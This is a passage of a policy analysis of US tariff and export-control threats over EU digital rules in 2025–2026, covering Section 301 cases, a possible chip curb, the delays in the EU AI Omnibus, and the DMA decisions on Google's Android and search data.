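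On 24 July, Trump wrote that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation", according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) adds that he expected "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". That would happen only if the Commission reversed them, which a tariff might persuade it to do, or if Google won in the EU's courts.

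A presidential post does not formally open an investigation. When the USTR opened one into German drug prices on 18 June 2026, for example, it requested consultations with Germany, set a deadline of 10 August for comments and scheduled a hearing for 22 September (USTR, 2026).

Nothing similar had happened in the digital case by 27 July, according to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026). In August, Covington still described it as an investigation the USTR "may initiate" and left it out of a table of pending cases. The USTR appears not to have formally opened the case by early December either, although the evidence for the autumn is thinner. If the USTR had opened it on the day of Trump's post and worked as fast as it did on forced labour, tariffs could have begun on 5 December.

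A Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, pointed out that Trump could turn to a dormant investigation of European digital taxes from his first term. This might have been a faster route to tariffs, but an investigation of taxes would be a poor basis for punishing the EU over a competition fine.

The administration has not explained the delay. One plausible reason is that threatening an investigation was more useful in negotiations than opening one. Once the USTR opens an investigation, it has to meet deadlines and hear from American importers who would pay the tariff. Opening one would also put the Turnberry deal at risk. But this is a guess, and the office may have been busy with dozens of other cases.

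In October 2026, POLITICO reported that the US had again warned that it would not cut tariffs on EU steel and various other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights advocate, quoted the report on 22 October. POLITICO relied on two unnamed people, who said the Commission had passed the message to EU governments the week before. The Commission declined to comment. The account is believable because it matches what Lutnick had said openly a year earlier.

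This threat was easier to carry out than the others, since the United States only had to leave a tariff in place. Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) reported on 1 December that duties on European steel and aluminium were still as high as 50%. This does not show that the DMA was the reason, because Trump had imposed the steel tariff on national security grounds before the August 2025 post and might have kept it anyway to protect American steelmakers.

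### Tariffs imposed for other reasons

European exporters faced new tariffs in 2026, but the stated reasons for them were not the foreign digital rules Trump had cited in his August 2025 threat.

| Tariff | Stated reason | Rate on EU goods | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency tariffs | Trade deficits | 15% on most goods | Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 |
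| Section 122 | Temporary balance-of-payments measure | 10% | Expired in July 2026 |
| Section 301, forced labour | Failure to keep out goods made with forced labour | 10% | In force since 24 July 2026 |
| Section 301, overcapacity | Excess manufacturing capacity | 15% | Proposed on 25 November 2026 |
| Section 232, steel and aluminium | National security | Up to 50% | In force |
| Section 301, digital rules | Fines on American technology companies | None set | Announced by Trump, apparently not opened |

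The forced-labour tariffs cover 60 economies. The EU's 10% rate includes the ordinary duty, so a product that already faced a 4% duty faces 10% in total, not 14%. The USTR has openly described the forced-labour and overcapacity cases as a way to "replace" the emergency tariffs, according to Orrick's *U.S. Imposes Far-Reaching Section 301 Tariffs* (2026). Two small businesses sued on 24 July, arguing that this use of Section 301 was unlawful.

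In the overcapacity case, the USTR criticised the EU's large-scale export financing. Comments on the proposed 15% tariff are due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). A hearing is planned for 25 January, so the tariff might begin in February or March (冯, *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, 2026). The USTR has suggested that the combined rate from the two cases would stay within the limits in its trade deals, which for most EU goods means 15% rather than 25%.

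Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the overcapacity findings absurd. He thought Trump wanted to use tariffs to extract further concessions from trading partners. He may be right that the official reasons are pretexts, but that doesn't mean the real reason is digital regulation. The same cases cover many countries without anything like the DMA. The EU also received the lowest forced-labour rate, and the proposed 15% equals the Turnberry cap. A tariff meant to punish the EU for its digital rules would more likely have exceeded the cap.

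The tariff on Brazil is a better example of one imposed over digital policy. On 22 July 2026, the United States began charging 25% on Brazilian goods, with exemptions for aircraft, medicines and many farm products. The USTR had opened the case behind the tariff on 15 July 2025, almost six weeks before Trump's post. The case covered digital trade and electronic payments, but also preferential tariffs for other countries, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. The USTR didn't set a separate rate for each complaint, so the share of the 25% due to digital rules can't be determined. The tariff shows that Trump was willing to punish a country partly over digital policy, but not that he was carrying out the August threat.

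### How a tariff would compare with the Google fine

Even a modest tariff on EU goods would raise far more than the fine that prompted the July threat. The United States imported about $606 billion of goods from the EU in 2024, according to US government trade figures. If it added 10 percentage points to the duty on all of them and imports stayed the same, the extra duty would be $60.6 billion a year, roughly 60 times the €890 million fine (about $1 billion).

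Imports would change, and the administration would probably exempt some products. If it exempted half of all imports by value and purchases of the rest fell by a fifth, the tariff would apply to about $242 billion of goods and raise $24 billion a year. An extra 10-point duty on less than 2% of EU imports would match the fine.

American importers pay the duty to the US government, so Google would receive none of this money and would still owe the fine. A Chicago shop that bought $100,000 of Italian tiles would owe an extra $10,000, which it could absorb, pass on to customers or try to recover by demanding a lower price from the supplier. The Italian company might lose sales even though it has nothing to do with search engines.

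That mismatch might create useful pressure, because tile makers and car companies could lobby their own governments to soften the DMA. But it also means Americans would bear part of the cost of defending a company with $403 billion in annual revenue from a fine of about 0.25% of that revenue.

### Could the United States cut off Europe's chips?

Export controls would have been faster than Section 301. The US Commerce Department decides which goods need an export licence for which destinations, and it already requires licences to send advanced AI chips to China. To target France, for example, it could require licences for sales to French buyers, then refuse the applications or leave them unanswered. Congress has exempted these decisions from most public-comment requirements and court review. Officials would still need to present a dispute over digital rules as a matter of national security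 or foreign policy.

France could not avoid such a rule by ordering chips from Taiwan. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, and the factories that make its chips use American technology, so US controls can apply to the chips even if they never pass through the United States.

Washington has come close to limiting AI chip sales to EU countries before. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports to most of the world. It exempted ten EU members, including France and Germany, but not the other 17, among them Poland. Trump's administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The rule was meant largely to keep chips away from China, not to change European laws, but it shows that US export controls could be applied to allies.

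Europe would have much to lose from US chip curbs, because no European company makes AI chips comparable to American ones in large numbers. Data centres could keep using the chips they had, so services would not stop overnight, but developers such as Mistral AI would struggle to get the computing power for larger models. The damage would grow as competitors elsewhere bought newer chips.

A general chip ban would also hurt American companies. Chipmakers would lose the EU's planned purchases, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Trump wanted to protect, need chips for their European data centres. He could exempt American-owned data centres, but Europeans could then rent computing power from them, and the ban would do much less damage.

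Chip curbs could also hurt American AI exports in the longer term. In July 2025, a month before his threat, Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI technology. Foreign governments have less reason to depend on that technology if Washington might withhold it over a tax. The EU could also retaliate by restricting sales of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. That would be dangerous for Europe, because it would disrupt the supply of the chips it wanted.

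Trump seems to have dropped the idea of restricting chip exports. The Associated Press and Bloomberg accounts of his July 2026 post describe an investigation and tariffs but don't mention chips, and none of the trade measures described above restricts chip exports. An informal delay in licensing would be harder to detect than a tariff, because the Commerce Department keeps individual licence applications confidential. But at the time of the original threat, companies could send advanced AI chips to most EU countries without a licence, so officials had few applications to delay.

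## Whether American pressure changed AI regulation

In 2026, after months of complaints from Washington, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers such as OpenAI and Google. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but late technical standards and European worries about competitiveness explain more of it. Meanwhile, the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act to make Google open Android and its search data to rival AI services.

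### Pressure before the August 2025 threat

Washington had objected to Europe's AI rules well before Trump's post. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025).

That spring, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). Developers can use the voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The letter called it "excessively burdensome", but the Commission refused to back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

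The Commission published the code in July 2025, and most developers of the most advanced models signed it. The letter did not stop the code, though lobbying may have weakened it. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, blamed large technology companies for softening the text. It is hard to tell what the American government's letter added to the companies' lobbying.

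The Commission was just as firm about the AI Act's timetable. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in July 2025, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) took this as a sign that American politics had not weakened Europe's position.

### How the AI Omnibus became law

Four months after Regnier ruled out a pause, the *Financial Times* reported on 7 November 2025 that the Commission planned to suspend parts of the AI Act under "intense pressure" from large technology companies and the US government. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act and other digital rules. The Irish Times also published the article, as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025). Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Sultan, *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*).

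The official's remark is good evidence that the two sides discussed the AI Act, but "engaging" could mean anything from explaining a plan to negotiating its contents. The article does not report what the Americans asked for or whether the Commission agreed to any of it.

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November, as part of a package that would also amend EU laws on privacy, data and cybersecurity. Euronews (2025) quoted Francine Cunningham, a regulatory specialist at the law firm Bird & Bird, who expected some resistance, partly because members of the European Parliament might not want to change laws they had only recently passed. But they had little time to argue, because the main high-risk rules would take effect on 2 August 2026 unless a new law delayed them by then.

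Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It changed the timetable as follows:

| Rule | Start date after the Omnibus | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
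| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | None |

The delay could last longer for some products. Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling private employers software that ranks job applicants. After the rules begin, it can keep selling the software without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

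The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. It moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into machinery's own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, where before they had to ensure it.

Other changes made the AI Act stricter. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers ordinary image generators if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions.

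The Omnibus expanded the responsibilities of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office was already responsible for systems that a company builds on its own model. It now also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same group, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. Many of the companies affected are American.

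### What happened to general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models got no extra time. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

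The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", received additional questions. Mätzler represents model developers and had found the office very cooperative before August.

Europe could still yield to American pressure by enforcing the rules weakly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that the EU's AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also complained that enforcement was below the level he wanted. But a shortage of staff and money could also lead to weak enforcement without any American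 involvement.

### Four explanations for the delay

The Omnibus changes did not favour American model developers, and the package did not weaken the laws Trump complained about most. We would have expected both if American pressure had shaped it. The Commission's package left the DMA and Digital Services Act alone, as the think tank CEPA pointed out, although Trump's August post had referred to them almost by name.

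The final law was also less generous to generative AI companies than the draft the *Financial Times* had described. That draft would have given companies with generative systems already on the market a one-year grace period and delayed fines for breaking transparency rules until August 2027. Those companies instead got four extra months to add machine-readable marks, and enforcement of the transparency rules began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

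The timing fits American pressure better. The Commission changed its mind between July and November 2025, a period that included the Turnberry trade deal and Trump's threat. The *Financial Times* reported that EU officials were wary of provoking White House retaliation. The delay to the high-risk AI rules also helped some American companies, since Meta and Alphabet had complained that the definition of high-risk AI was too broad.

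If lobbying by companies drove the changes, they should include later deadlines and narrower definitions, and should benefit European firms too. The high-risk changes fit this well, especially the special treatment of machinery, an important European industry. In July 2025, before Trump's threat, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause. They also wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, but they did not get this.

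The third explanation is that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards turn broad legal requirements, such as making a system accurate and robust, into specific steps. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it must work out what the law requires, and may have to redo the work later.

Late standards would justify delaying the high-risk rules and little else, which is close to what the EU did. In the law's preamble, Parliament and the Council cited the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Lawmakers have an interest in giving a technical reason for a political decision, but White & Case also noted that many of the standards were unfinished. However, the standards were already behind schedule in July 2025, when the Commission was refusing a pause, so they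 don't fully explain why it changed its mind. They also don't explain the weaker rule on staff training.

The EU's competitiveness agenda explains more of these smaller changes. The European Commission wanted to cut compliance costs across many laws, and its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the Omnibus as part of that effort. This explanation would predict relief for growing European companies, and the Omnibus did extend small-business concessions to somewhat larger companies. None of the explanations, including this one, would predict the new bans.

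Concerns about competitiveness and American pressure partly overlap. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) suggests that European policymakers feared strict early rules would put their companies at a further disadvantage while they relied on American digital infrastructure. That dependence could make Europe cautious even without American threats.

American pressure most plausibly made the Commission more willing to propose a delay in November 2025. European companies' demands and the missing standards would probably have led to some delay anyway. None of this evidence links a particular amendment to an American request.

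### Europe's measures on Android and search data

On 16 July 2026, eleven days before the Omnibus took effect, the Commission issued two binding decisions on how Google must comply with the DMA. The first concerns Android, which runs on about 60% of Europeans' mobile phones. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can use Android features that competing assistants mostly cannot.

Google must open 11 of these features to competitors free of charge, including on phones that other companies make. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services gives examples. A user could wake a rival assistant by voice while the screen was off, then ask it to order dinner through a food delivery app. The assistant would operate the app in the background. Google must also give rivals any new functions it adds to these features as soon as its own services get them.

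Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

Users must consent before an assistant gets this access. For five sensitive features, including control of other apps, Google can also require proof that the assistant meets privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) calls this a shift towards flexibility since the April draft, because it gives Google back some control over who gets access. The Commission had also consulted Google and other companies on the draft, and there are obvious security reasons to vet software that can operate a person's other apps, so the change was not necessarily a concession to Washington.

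The second decision requires Google to share anonymised data about what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. Chatbots that can search the web are eligible, although Google's earlier offer excluded them. They can use the data to improve their search services, but not to train general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing the data, plus a reasonable return. It must start sharing in January 2027.

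Greer called the two decisions "a de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft" in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He also said they endangered users' privacy and security.

The complaint about forced transfer has some merit, because the data is valuable and Google would not choose to sell it to competitors on these terms. But "theft" is a poor description of a sale at a regulated price, and Google does not have to reveal its search algorithm.

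Privacy is also a serious concern, because searches can reveal who a person is. In 2006, reporters identified a woman from search records that the internet company AOL had published without names. The Commission's method should make such identification much harder. Google must separate each user's queries from one another, remove those with rare terms, and ensure that at least 1,000 users share the same combination of location, device type and language.

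Greer's objection also leaves out the American companies that could benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Gemini, and neither decision reserves access for European companies. So the measures may move some business from one American company to others.

By October 2026 the Commission had also extended the DSA further into AI by designating OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it under the law's strictest duties. That month Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO report.

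### Results outside the EU

Before the August threat, Canada made a clear concession to American trade pressure, but over a tax. Its 3% digital services tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June. Two days later Canada cancelled the payment and promised to repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. The timing makes it hard to doubt that Trump's pressure worked.

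In March 2026, the USTR's annual report on trade barriers still listed the tax that Canada had promised to repeal, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026). St. Louis works for Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes the administration's trade policy.

South Korea made a more limited promise, saying in a joint statement with the United States in November 2025 that American companies would not face discrimination under its platform rules. Its competition law for large platforms was still a proposal when the USTR listed it the following March. American pressure may have helped delay the law, but Korean politicians and companies also disagreed about it. South Korea's separate AI law took effect as planned in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines.

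American pressure did not stop Brazil's government from proposing new rules. In September 2025, weeks after Trump's threat and with steep American tariffs already in force, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a bill on competition in digital markets and signed a law to protect children online. The digital markets bill was also on the USTR's list in 2026.

Britain kept its digital tax and its digital competition law. Whether American pressure affected its AI regulation is less clear. The British press reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a planned AI bill, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, American influence helped delay the bill, but this was six months before the August threat, and the reports described a wish for good relations more than a response to tariffs.

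Washington has also used trade agreements to stop countries from adopting new rules. Malaysia, for example, agreed in October 2025 not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. USTR (2026) said such agreements were eliminating long-standing trade barriers. But St. Louis argues that countries should not feel bound by promises they made under pressure from tariffs that the Supreme Court has since ruled illegal.

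The USTR's list of complaints has also grown. In 2025 it named six jurisdictions for digital competition laws or for rules that make platforms share revenue with local industries. In 2026 it named nine for competition laws or proposals alone. This might mean that more countries are regulating, or that the USTR is objecting to more of what they do.

The EU's AI Act appeared on the list in both years. The 2026 report added AI policies in five other jurisdictions, but it objected mainly to industrial policy that favours local companies. For example, it criticised Japan's subsidies for domestic AI and government purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador.

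### Washington's position in November 2026

By November 2026, Trump had become more willing to accept some guardrails on AI at home, but not international rules. On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. At the same summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

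News outlets reported a key word in Trump's speech differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported "robust". The first version is mainly an objection to international governance and might leave room for national laws, while the second would cover any strict AI law, including the EU's. Trump added that the United States would not allow anyone to "control and stifle" the technology, but the reports do not mention a new tariff or chip restriction to back that up.
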